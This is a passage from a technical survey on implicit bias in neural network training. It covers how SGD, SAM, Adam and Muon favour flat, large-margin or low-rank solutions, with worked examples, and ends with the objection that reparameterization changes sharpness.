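Three groups proved more general results of this kind in 2020 and 2021: Blanc and colleagues; Damian, Ma and Lee; and Li, Wang and Arora. For a network with one output and squared loss, the trace of the Hessian at a perfect fit is the average squared gradient of the output, and label noise makes the batch gradients vary in proportion to this trace. Once such a network fits the data, label noise therefore moves it slowly along the surface of perfect fits toward a smaller trace. When matrices replace a and b, the smallest possible trace grows with the nuclear norm of their product, so flattening can also favour low rank. Cohen and colleagues point out that the existing analyses hold only in limiting cases, such as very small steps, and only when the loss is already near zero.

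### Flattening on purpose

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes flatness an explicit goal. Each update has two steps:

1. Move a distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest: ε = ρ∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖.
2. Compute the gradient there and apply it to the original parameters: θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ + ε).

The point θ + ε estimates where the loss is highest within distance ρ of the parameters θ, so SAM approximately minimizes that highest loss. This is close to the measure of sharpness that Keskar and colleagues used. SAM needs a second gradient computation at every update.

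Near a perfect fit of the a·b model, each SAM update multiplies a² − b² by about 1 − 2ηρ², even without noise in the labels. With η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, this difference halves about every 3,500 updates. Whether the flatter networks that SAM finds also predict better is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment.

### When noise leads to sharper solutions

SAM penalizes the rise in loss around a solution, while batch noise penalizes the variation among gradients. When a model has a single output and is trained with label noise, reducing this variation also reduces the trace of the Hessian. Xu and colleagues show that this need not be true when the model has several outputs.

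They study a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by D matrices in turn:

f(x) = W_D ⋯ W_1 x

The labels are y = Vx + ε, where V is a fixed matrix and the noise ε can have a different variance in each output. Multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix and the next by its inverse leaves the function unchanged, so there are infinitely many best fits, and their sharpness, measured by the trace of the Hessian, has no upper limit.

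The derivation takes the penalized loss from the small-step analysis and finds its exact minima as η goes to zero, instead of solving the motion of SGD step by step. Of all the best fits, these minima are the ones where the batch gradients vary least. They all have the same Hessian eigenvalues, so the final sharpness depends on the data and the depth of the network, not on where training started. A run from a flat starting point therefore gets sharper and a run from a sharp one gets flatter, though both end with the same sharpness. This makes the rise or fall of sharpness during training a poor guide to what SGD favours.

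The trace of the Hessian adds up the squared gradients of all the outputs with equal weight, while the variation among batch gradients weights each output by its noise. If the noise has the same variance in every output and is uncorrelated between them, the two sums are proportional, and SGD reaches the flattest of the best fits. Xu and colleagues prove that it does so only in this case. Otherwise, a solution with small gradients for the noisy outputs and large ones for the less noisy outputs can have less variation but be sharper overall.

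The smallest example has two layers, two inputs and two outputs. The inputs are independent with variance 1, V is the identity, and the noise has standard deviation 1 in the first output and σ in the second. Their formula gives these values:

| Noise in second output, σ | Trace at the solution that SGD favours | Smallest possible trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 18.7 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 146 | 8 |
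| 0.001 | 1,418 | 8 |

For σ = 0.01, one solution carries the second input through a hidden unit with an incoming weight of 0.12 and an outgoing weight of 8.4, which multiply to about 1, as required. The small incoming weight keeps the unit's activity low, so noise in the first output causes only small gradients in the weight connecting the unit to that output. The second output has hardly any noise for the large outgoing weight to amplify. The solution is steep because a small change to the incoming weight has a large effect on the second output.

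Let κ be the ratio of the largest noise variance to the smallest. When the noise and the relation between inputs and labels have full rank, the trace is at least a constant times D√κ and at most another constant times Dκ. The trace can therefore become arbitrarily large even though much flatter fits exist. When the matrices in the problem share their principal directions, the largest eigenvalue has bounds of the same form.

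Xu and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks with equal and unequal label noise:

- Three-layer linear networks reached the predicted minimum sharpness when both outputs had noise of standard deviation 10. They became much sharper when one output had 10 and the other 0.1.
- Two-layer networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) also became sharper under unequal noise, both when they learned to imitate another network and when they learned to classify handwritten digits with noisy labels.
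- A recurrent network and a small transformer, also trained to imitate other networks, showed the same pattern with both squared error and cross-entropy.

Sharpness rose as the noise became more unequal, then levelled off. They attribute this plateau to training time, since very unequal noise requires very long runs to reach the sharpest solutions. When they switched the linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training, the sharpening stopped. This is good evidence that batch noise causes the sharpening, and it distinguishes the effect from the progressive sharpening of full-batch training.

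The nonlinear networks were tiny, with four hidden units in those that learned by imitation, and the experimenters added the label noise themselves. Xu and colleagues suggest that noise is naturally unequal in language models, because words like "the" are easier to predict than nouns and verbs. If so, batch noise may contribute to sharpening in transformers, but they did not test this on real text.

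The "arbitrarily sharp" result also holds only in the limit of small steps. At a step size of 0.01, a minimum whose largest Hessian eigenvalue exceeds 200 is unstable, no matter how little the gradients vary between batches. Xu and colleagues say that their theory does not explain the edge of stability, and that a very large learning rate might suppress the sharpening.

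## Why does gradient descent find large-margin classifiers?

The arguments about sharpness apply to training that reaches a minimum. Training with the usual logistic loss never reaches one if the classifier's weights can separate the two classes. The weights keep growing and the loss keeps falling toward zero, but the direction of the weights converges. For a linear classifier trained by gradient descent, it converges to the direction that puts the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. Other optimizers can favor a large margin measured in a different norm.

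### A loss with no minimum

A linear classifier computes a score w·x and predicts class +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. With labels y = ±1, the product y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−y(w·x))), which is close to e^(−y(w·x)) when that product is large.

If some w classifies every training example correctly, the data are linearly separable. Then 2w makes the same predictions with a lower loss, 3w has a lower loss still, and no finite w is best. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent with a small enough fixed step size then behaves as

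w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example y(w·x) ≥ 1. For almost all datasets the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded, so the direction of w(t) approaches that of ŵ. The distance from an example to the boundary is y(w·x)/‖w‖. If the smallest y(w·x) is 1, the nearest example is at distance 1/‖w‖, so the shortest such vector has the largest margin.

Gradient descent finds a large margin because of how the loss weights the examples. Each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−y(w·x)), where y(w·x) is its score. If two examples have scores of 10 and 20, the first counts about 22,000 times as much as the second. After the weights double, the scores are 20 and 40, and the ratio is almost 500 million. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary, the support vectors, contribute noticeably to the gradient, and w becomes a combination of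 them with non-negative coefficients, which is the condition that identifies ŵ. The exponential weighting also explains the logarithmic growth, because when the smallest score is log t, the gradient is about 1/t, and steps of size 1/t add up to about log t.

Unlike in linear regression, the starting point doesn't affect the outcome here, because the weights grow until it is negligible by comparison. The shape of the loss does matter. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the result fails for losses that decrease too slowly as the score grows.

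### Why it takes so long

Take a positive example at (1, 0) and a negative one at (0, −2), with the exponential loss e^(−w₁) + e^(−2w₂). The shortest vector with w₁ ≥ 1 and 2w₂ ≥ 1 is (1, 0.5), whose boundary lies 0.894 from both examples. Gradient descent from zero with very small steps gives

w₁ = ln(1 + t), w₂ = ½ ln(1 + 4t)

where t is the number of steps times the step size.

| t | w₁ | w₂ | w₂/w₁ | Loss | Distance to nearest example |
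| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.40 | 1.86 | 0.774 | 0.12 | 0.791 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 4.15 | 0.600 | 0.0012 | 0.857 |
| 10⁶ | 13.8 | 7.60 | 0.550 | 0.0000012 | 0.876 |
| limit | ∞ | ∞ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.894 |

For large t the ratio w₂/w₁ is about 0.5 + 0.69/ln t. Halving its distance from 0.5 therefore requires squaring the training time, for example from 10⁶ to 10¹². Soudry and colleagues proved that such slow convergence is typical, with the loss falling like 1/t while the direction approaches its limit only like 1/log t. Nacson and colleagues improved the rate to log t/√t for linear models with exponential loss by enlarging the steps as the gradients shrink.

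The slow convergence could explain why it sometimes helps to continue training after the training error has reached zero. It also explains why the loss on held-out data can rise while accuracy improves, since the loss on a misclassified example grows with the weights. Soudry and colleagues saw this in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 percent. But most of that improvement came by epoch 400, when the validation error was already 9.1 percent and the network still misclassified 0.07 percent of the training examples.

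### From linear classifiers to networks

The argument extends to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by c multiplies the output by c^L. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without bias terms are homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers. Here too, scaling up the parameters lowers the loss without changing any prediction, so the quantity to track is the normalized margin, which is the smallest value of y·f(x; θ) over the training set, divided by ‖θ‖^L.

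Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that once the loss is low enough to guarantee perfect training accuracy, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases. They also showed that any direction the parameters settle into is a stationary point of the problem

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to y·f(x; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, added that the parameters settle into a single direction. Both results for ReLU networks assume infinitely small steps.

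The a·b model is homogeneous with L = 2. If it has to classify x = 1 as positive, the problem is to minimize a² + b² subject to ab ≥ 1. The solution with positive weights is (1, 1), which was also the flattest fit under squared loss. Small steps still preserve a² − b², but both weights now grow without bound, so their ratio tends to 1. A run from (10, 0), which stopped near (10, 0.1) under squared loss, now turns toward the direction (1, 1). However, the weights come within 10 percent of each other only when ab reaches about 524, and by then the exponential loss is around 10⁻²²⁷.

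### What a stationary point guarantees

A stationary point, or KKT point, of the margin problem meets all the constraints, and no small change to θ reduces its length to first order without breaking one of them. For a linear classifier, any such point gives the maximum margin. For a network, it need not be the shortest θ that meets the constraints, even among nearby ones, just as a point where a curve has zero slope need not be the bottom of a dip.

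Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, worked out when the stationary point is an optimum. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps reaches the global optimum in fully connected linear networks of any depth. In two-layer ReLU networks, it may not reach even a local optimum, and for some datasets this failure occurs with positive probability from a random start.

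For example, suppose two positive examples lie at (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), and the network has two hidden ReLU units. A single unit that points straight up can classify both, but it needs a strength of 4 (the length of its incoming weights times its outgoing weight) to give each a score of 1. Two units, one pointing at each example, need a strength of only 0.97 each. Yet the one-unit solution is stationary, because while the second unit's weights are all zero, small changes to them have no first-order effect. Vardi and colleagues prove that the stationary point of a two-layer ReLU network is at least a local optimum if every hidden unit receives a non-zero input from every training example and no weights are shared.

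The claim that gradient descent maximizes the margin is therefore too strong for networks. Bias terms and residual connections also break homogeneity, although *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to some non-homogeneous networks.

Regression with ReLU units has a similar gap between typical and worst cases. In *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models with one or two units and squared loss. On sufficiently high-dimensional random data, gradient descent ends close to, but not exactly at, the fit with the smallest norm. Earlier work had shown that no such rule holds for every dataset.

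### The optimizer and the architecture choose the norm

Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given Euclidean length. Measuring the step in another norm gives a different procedure and a different margin. Suppose the only training example is a positive one at (2, 1). The gradient always lies along (2, 1), and each procedure, starting from zero, keeps moving in one direction:

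| Norm that limits the step | Procedure | Direction of w | Smallest w with score 1 | Score for new input (1, −1.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Euclidean length | gradient descent | (2, 1) | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.1 |
| Largest coordinate | sign descent | (1, 1) | (0.33, 0.33) | −0.17 |
| Sum of coordinates | coordinate descent | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |

Sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, puts the new input in a different class from the other two.

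Architecture can also change the norm. If each weight is a product, wᵢ = aᵢbᵢ, then ½(aᵢ² + bᵢ²) is smallest when the two factors have equal size, and its value there is |wᵢ|. A small Euclidean norm in the parameters therefore means a small sum of |wᵢ| in the classifier, which favors using few inputs. Gradient descent is sure to share this preference only if it reaches the global optimum of the margin problem.

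Adam, a standard optimizer for large models, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. When gradients change slowly, this ratio is close to 1 or −1, so Adam resembles sign descent. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that in linear models Adam reaches the maximum margin in the max-norm, which is the largest absolute value of any coordinate.

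Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It computes a running average of the gradient and sets all of that average's non-zero singular values to 1. The corresponding norm is the spectral norm, a matrix's largest singular value. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) extended both results to networks with smooth activations, where the limit is again a stationary point. They also trained two-layer networks to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Normalized gradient descent ended with the largest Euclidean margin, Muon with the largest spectral margin, and Adam and a sign-based method with the largest max-norm margins.

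### Where the results on Adam disagree

These theorems depend on whether the analysis includes ε, the small constant that Adam adds to its denominator in practice to avoid dividing by zero. Zhang, Zou and Cao left it out, while earlier analyses that kept it showed that Adam converges to the classifier with the largest Euclidean margin, as gradient descent does. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, reconcile these results. While gradients are much larger than ε, Adam behaves like sign descent and approaches the classifier with the largest max-norm margin. Once gradients are much smaller than ε, the denominator is nearly constant and Adam behaves like gradient descent, but by then the weights are so large that their direction hardly changes.

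In full-batch training of a linear model with a step size that shrinks like 1/√t, the number of steps before the updates become almost proportional to the gradient grows like (log 1/ε)², whereas the number needed to get near the Euclidean margin grows like a power of 1/ε. In experiments with ε = 10⁻¹¹, about 83 percent of the gap between the max-norm and Euclidean solutions remained after the updates had become almost proportional to the gradient. The max-norm result is therefore the better guide for a run of realistic length in this setting.

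Small batches can also change which margin Adam maximizes. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) constructed datasets on which Adam, run without ε and with one example per step, converges to the classifier with the largest Euclidean margin.

The learning-rate schedule matters most for deep networks. The extension to networks with L layers requires a rate that falls faster than t^(1/L − 1), or t^(−2/3) for three layers. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) later studied rates that fall more slowly or not at all. With a constant rate and more than two layers, the squared gradients shrink slightly faster than Adam's running average of them decays, so large gradients from early training permanently fix the relative sizes of the denominators. Adam then becomes gradient descent with a separate step size for each weight, and it favors a Euclidean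 margin in which each weight counts differently. This weighting depends on the run, and Gronich and Vardi prove that in deep linear networks no single norm describes all runs. In their three-layer ReLU networks, the max-norm margin was largest under the fastest-falling rate and smallest under constant or nearly constant rates.

Muon has a similar problem. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, point out that practical versions approximate the singular-value step with a fixed number of polynomial iterations and add a small constant to a denominator. As the gradient vanishes, the update becomes proportional to it, so in linear classification Muon reaches the same Euclidean margin as gradient descent. Without the constant, it may reach neither that margin nor the spectral margin. They recover the spectral margin by letting the number of iterations grow with the logarithm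 of training time.

### Is a large-margin classifier simple?

A maximum-margin classifier is simple in the sense that it has the smallest norm of all classifiers that give every example a score of at least 1. Vardi notes that standard bounds guarantee lower error on new data when the margin is large. If the weight vector w has length 1, the margin is γ and no input is longer than R, then moving w by less than γ/R cannot change the predicted class of any training example. A large margin therefore allows the weights to be rounded coarsely and described in fewer bits, as a flat minimum does. This kind of flatness concerns classification errors at a fixed weight length, whereas the logistic loss looks flatter merely because the weights grow.

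But a small norm differs from a short description because the norm depends on the units of the inputs. For the example at (2, 1), the Euclidean solution (0.4, 0.2) gets 80 percent of its score from the first input. Recording the second input in units ten times smaller turns the example into (2, 10). The information is the same, but the first input now supplies only 4 percent of the score. Minimizing the sum of the absolute values of the weights gives a solution that uses only one input, but the change of units switches that input from the first to the second. When two cues predict the label equally well, minimizing either norm favors the cue with larger numerical values, even if the other is easier to describe.

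A larger margin in one norm also does not make an optimizer better than another, as *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) points out. Fan and Szepesvári find that when Adam's classifier eventually drifts from the max-norm solution toward the Euclidean one, its accuracy on new data can rise or fall, depending on how the data are distributed.

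## Why does gradient descent find low-rank solutions?

Low rank corresponds more closely to a short description than a small norm does. A 100 × 100 matrix has 10,000 entries, but if its rank is 5, 975 numbers are enough to specify it. Unlike a norm, rank also stays the same when an input is recorded in different units. Gradient descent often finds low-rank matrices when it learns a matrix as a product of other matrices. In such a product, large singular values grow faster than small ones, so a run that starts near zero can fit the data with a few large singular values while the rest are still small.

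### Filling in a matrix

Suppose a table has a row for each of 943 people and a column for each of 1,682 films, and most of the ratings are missing. If people's tastes depend on a few factors, the full table has approximately low rank, and the known ratings may determine the others. But if a model has a separate parameter for every entry, gradient descent from zero will fit the known ratings and leave the missing ones at zero, because the loss does not depend on the missing entries.

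Matrix factorization writes the table as a product W = W₂W₁. If the two factors are large enough, the model can still represent any table. But changing one entry of W₂ now changes a whole row of the product, and changing one entry of W₁ changes a whole column, so fitting the known ratings also changes the missing ones.

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, compared three ways of fitting a public set of film ratings of this size:

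| Method | Error on held-out ratings | Nuclear norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent on the entries themselves | 1.000 | 20,912 |
| Gradient descent on two factors, starting near zero | 0.263 | 8,876 |
| Choosing the fit with the smallest nuclear norm | 0.288 | 8,391 |

They conjectured that gradient descent on the factors converges to the fit with the smallest nuclear norm if the steps are small enough and it starts close enough to zero. They proved this for measurements whose matrices commute (AB = BA for every pair), and the conjecture held approximately in most of their experiments. On the film data, though, gradient descent ended with a nuclear norm 6 percent above the minimum and predicted better than the minimum-norm fit.

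Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, compared gradient descent on products of two, three and four factors with nuclear-norm minimization, using 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. When they revealed many entries, every method recovered the matrix. When they revealed fewer, gradient descent found a matrix with a higher nuclear norm but a lower effective rank than nuclear-norm minimization did. Effective rank is a smoothed count of the singular values in which small ones count for little. Gradient descent also recovered the original matrix more accurately, and three or four factors did better than two.

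Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) disproved the conjecture with counterexamples in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*. They also showed that, under some assumptions, gradient descent on two factors from an extremely small initialization is equivalent to a greedy procedure that first looks for a rank-1 fit and raises the rank only when necessary.

### Large singular values grow first

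For a product of N factors, Arora and colleagues derived how fast each singular value σ of the product changes under gradient descent with infinitely small steps:

dσ/dt = N σ^(2 − 2/N) g

Here g is the rate at which the loss would fall if σ alone increased. The formula assumes that the factors start out balanced, which is approximately true when the initial weights are small and random. With N = 1 there is no factorization, and the speed depends only on g. With N = 2 the speed is also proportional to σ, so a small singular value grows exponentially, and a small difference in g between two singular values becomes a large difference in their sizes. With more factors the gap widens further.

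Suppose the target has singular values 2 and 1, all its entries are known, and both singular values of the product start at 0.000001 with the right singular vectors. Then g is the distance still to go, and the equation can be solved:

| Number of factors | Time until the larger value reaches 1 | Smaller value at that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.0014 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.000008 |

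In this example the smaller value eventually reaches 1 too, because fitting the data requires it. When entries are missing, the larger values alone may fit all the known entries. The loss and g are then zero, so the smaller values stop changing.

### How the size of the starting weights matters

The effect depends on starting near zero. Diagonal linear networks show how much, because they keep the multiplication but leave out the singular vectors. They are linear models in which each weight is built from its own parameters, for example wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², with every uᵢ and vᵢ starting at the same value α. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, proved that if gradient descent with infinitely small steps reaches a perfect fit, it is the one that minimizes

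Q(w) = α² Σ q(wᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

For small z, q(z) is about z²/4, so a large α leads to the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| log |z|. As α goes to zero, Q becomes proportional to the sum of the |wᵢ|, which favors sparse solutions (those with few non-zero weights). If the only training example has input (2, 1) and target 1, the result changes with α as follows:

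| Starting value α | Final weights |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.400, 0.199) |
| 0.1 | (0.467, 0.067) |
| 0.01 | (0.496, 0.007) |
| limit as α → 0 | (0.5, 0) |

Which solution gradient descent finds can make a large difference to prediction. When only r of d inputs matter, the sparse solution generalizes well from a number of examples proportional to r log d, while the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm needs a number proportional to d.

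The starting scale α may have to be extremely small if two inputs are almost equally useful. For an input of (1.1, 1), reducing the second weight to 0.01 with two layers requires an α of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. With three layers (wᵢ = uᵢ³ − vᵢ³), an α of 0.025 is enough. Woodworth and colleagues proved that, in general, two layers can need an exponentially small α, while three or more need only a polynomially small one. They suggest that this may be why deeper factorizations did better in the experiments on matrix completion.

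When the initial parameters are large, they change so little relative to their size that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. This is called the "kernel" regime, and its opposite is the "rich" regime. Very wide networks can enter the kernel regime even when their initial outputs are small. In experiments with nonlinear networks, Woodworth and colleagues found that standard initializations lie near the boundary between the two regimes.

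In *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) showed that gradient descent and SGD with finite steps of realistic size minimize the same kind of function, but as if from a different starting point. The shift in starting point is at most proportional to the largest step size. When all the weights are positive, the shift makes their effective starting values smaller, which favors sparsity. However, it can shrink some starting values more than others, which favors some inputs over others.

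García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, cite earlier theory that in sparse regression, large steps improve SGD's solutions but worsen those of full-batch gradient descent. They derived equations that predict the loss and the trace of the Hessian during SGD with a fixed step size when the number of inputs is large. In their simulations, large steps could make the loss jump while the trace fell sharply, much like the catapults of full-batch gradient descent.

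### Rank can fall while every norm grows

The nuclear-norm conjecture might have failed only because it named the wrong norm. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, ruled this out with a 2 × 2 matrix in which three entries are known:

[[x, 1], [1, 0]]

Any x fits. The two singular values always multiply to 1, so as one grows the other shrinks:

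| x | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 10.1 and 0.099 | 10.2 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

Every norm goes to infinity as x does, so minimizing any norm would keep x bounded, while minimizing rank would send x to infinity.

Razin and Cohen proved that gradient descent with infinitely small steps on two or more balanced factors often does the second. The determinant of the product cannot change sign during training, and for a random start it is positive with probability one half. Every perfect fit has determinant −1, so a run that starts with a positive determinant can approach a perfect fit but never reach one. To keep the determinant positive, x times the lower-right entry must stay above the product of the other two entries, which approaches 1. When the lower-right entry has fallen to 0.01,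 x must be at least about 100, and as the loss goes to zero, x grows without limit.

The example doesn't depend on the lower-right entry being exactly zero. If that entry should be 0.01 instead, a run that starts with a positive determinant and reaches zero loss ends with x at 100 or more, although the fit with the smallest nuclear norm has x = 0.01. But x need not grow if the determinant starts negative. The result therefore rules out norms as a general explanation, but it doesn't show that gradient descent always minimizes rank.

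### When the flattest solution has the smallest nuclear norm

Flatness and simplicity do provably coincide in one case. Take a two-layer linear network with d inputs and d outputs, and suppose the inputs are white, meaning that they have mean zero and variance 1 and are uncorrelated. If the target for input x is Mx, the average of ½‖W₂W₁x − Mx‖² is

L = ½‖W₂W₁ − M‖²

where the squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. The trace of the Hessian at a perfect fit follows in three steps:

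1. Adding a small number t to the entry of W₁ in row i and column j adds t times column i of W₂ to column j of the product. The loss rises by ½t² times that column's squared length, so the second derivative is the squared length.
2. Summing over i gives ‖W₂‖². There are d values of j, so the entries of W₁ contribute d‖W₂‖² in total. By the same argument, the entries of W₂ contribute d‖W₁‖².
3. The trace is therefore d(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²).

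Let ‖M‖\* be the nuclear norm of M. A standard inequality states that ‖M‖\* ≤ ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖ whenever W₂W₁ = M, and the right-hand side is at most ½(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²). Equality is possible: write M as UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, and give each factor half of it, W₂ = UΣ^½ and W₁ = Σ^½Vᵀ. Each factor then has a squared norm equal to the sum of M's singular values. So

smallest ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² = 2‖M‖\*, and smallest trace = 2d‖M‖\*

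With 1 × 1 matrices, this is the a·b model with target m. When ab = m, a² + b² = 2|m| + (|a| − |b|)², so the smallest value of a² + b² is 2|m|. For the 2 × 2 identity matrix, the nuclear norm is 2 and the smallest trace is 8, as in the example of unequal label noise.

*Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery* (Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2022) proves the same equivalence for rectangular matrices, with a trace scaled to allow for the different dimensions. The equivalence is less powerful than it looks, because white inputs determine M completely. All the perfect fits therefore compute the same function, and flatness only settles how M is divided between the factors.

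Flatness can choose between functions only when the data don't fully determine M, and in that case the formula for the smallest trace is different. Ding and colleagues show that the smallest trace for a given matrix is proportional to the nuclear norm of a rescaled version of it. In matrix completion, the rescaling multiplies each row and column by the square root of the number of known entries in it. For Razin and Cohen's matrix, the smallest trace is 2√(x² + 8), which is lowest at x = 0. The flattest fit therefore has the smallest nuclear norm and the highest effective rank, while gradient descent from a small start can move x away from 0, which raises the nuclear norm and lowers the effective rank. A large step size would limit how far x can move. At x = 100 the trace is at least 200. With three known entries, at most three eigenvalues are positive, so the largest is at least about 67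 and steps above about 0.03 are unstable.

With enough random measurements, the rescaling hardly matters. Ding and colleagues consider measurements that are each a sum of the matrix's entries with random Gaussian weights. They prove that the flattest solutions of a two-layer factorization recover a rank-r matrix exactly with high probability, provided the number of measurements exceeds a constant times r times the matrix's larger dimension. For matrix completion they prove only approximate recovery, although their experiments suggest that recovery is exact.

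*The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to any number of layers. It assumes a restricted isometry property, which requires the average squared measurement of every rank-1 matrix to be within a factor of 1 ± δ of its squared norm. The flattest solution then has a nuclear norm at most (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) times the minimum, or at most 22 percent above it for δ = 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the flattest solution approximates a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from about 1,000 measurements, while the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries needs about 10,000. These theorems don't show that training reaches the flattest solution, though label noise is known to move SGD toward a smaller Hessian trace.

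Even this link depends on which parameters the network has. In diagonal networks with L layers, the flattest solution minimizes the sum of |wᵢ|^(2 − 2/L), up to rescaling. As L grows, this sum approaches the squared Euclidean norm, and the preference for sparse solutions disappears. Yet training the same networks from small initial weights gives sparse solutions at every depth. Gatmiry and colleagues attribute the difference between diagonal and full matrices to the off-diagonal weights, which contribute to the curvature even when they are zero.

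### Classifiers and nonlinear networks

In classification, depth can favor low rank even when a higher rank would separate the classes better. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studied deep linear classifiers trained with cross-entropy and no explicit regularization. If L + 1 matrices each have norm 1 and r equal singular values, and their singular vectors line up, their product has norm r^(−L/2). For ten classes and L = 4, this norm is 1/81 at rank 9 and 1/4 at rank 2. The low-rank solution therefore produces scores about 20 times larger with weights of the same size, which lowers its loss.

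The drawback of lower rank is that the classes lie closer together. At rank 9, all pairs of class directions can be 96 degrees apart. The best rank-2 arrangement spaces the ten classes evenly around a circle, with neighbors only 36 degrees apart. Garrod and colleagues prove that this rank-2 arrangement is optimal in the limit of infinite depth, among solutions with certain symmetries, and they suggest that low-rank solutions may generalize worse. They also found that greater width pushes randomly initialized networks toward higher rank, which may be why the rank-9 arrangement is common in practice.

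There is less theory for nonlinear networks. Razin and Cohen found experimentally that gradient descent also favors low rank when it learns a tensor (an array with more than two dimensions) as a sum of products, which corresponds to a particular kind of nonlinear network. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tracked the weight matrices of image classifiers, image generators, speech recognizers and language models during training, and found that they tended toward low effective rank across these tasks. The middle layers had lower effective rank when the networks learned true labels than when they learned random ones.

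Yunis also trained transformers on modular addition, a task on which networks sometimes start to generalize long after they have memorized the training data. With 30 percent of the data and weight decay, this late improvement coincided with a sharp fall in the rank of the weights. Without weight decay, neither happened within the training time, so gradient descent alone cannot explain that fall in rank. But when Yunis used 90 percent of the data, the weights became low-rank early in training even without weight decay.

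## Does the reparameterization objection defeat flatness?

The sharpness of a trained network can't by itself measure how simple its function is, because different weights can give the same function with a different sharpness. Dinh and colleagues argued from this that flatness, as usually defined, doesn't explain why networks generalize. They are right about the usual measures, but some newer measures give the same value for equivalent weights, and ordinary sharpness can still influence which solution training reaches.

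### Rescaling the layers

Multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. In a network with one hidden layer, multiplying all the first-layer weights by α and dividing all the second-layer weights by α therefore leaves the function unchanged. In the a·b model, α = 10 turns (1, 1) into (10, 0.1). Each hidden unit can also have its own α, and swapping hidden units doesn't change the function either. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) points out that some of the flatness around a solution therefore comes from how the network represents its function rather than from the function itself.

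Dinh and colleagues worked out what rescaling does to all three measures of flatness.

**Volume.** Around a minimum there is a small box of weights in which the loss stays within some tolerance. Rescaling turns it into another box with the same losses and α^(n₁ − n₂) times the volume, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of weights in the two layers. A digit classifier with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has n₁ = 78,400 and n₂ = 1,000, so even α = 1.01 multiplies the volume by about 10³³⁴. If the layers have the same number of weights, the volume doesn't change, but widely spaced values of α give infinitely many boxes that don't overlap. All these boxes lie in one connected low-loss region. That region has infinite volume for every minimum in which neither layer is all zeros, so volume cannot rank these minima.

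Rescaling changes curvature by dividing the second derivatives for the first layer by α² and multiplying those for the second layer by α². Unless the Hessian is zero, the choice of α can make its largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. A measure that tolerates a few steep directions has the same problem in deep networks, because one can shrink every layer except the smallest and enlarge the smallest to compensate. If the Hessian has 50,000 non-zero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has 1,000 weights, this rescaling can push at least 49,000 eigenvalues above any chosen bound.

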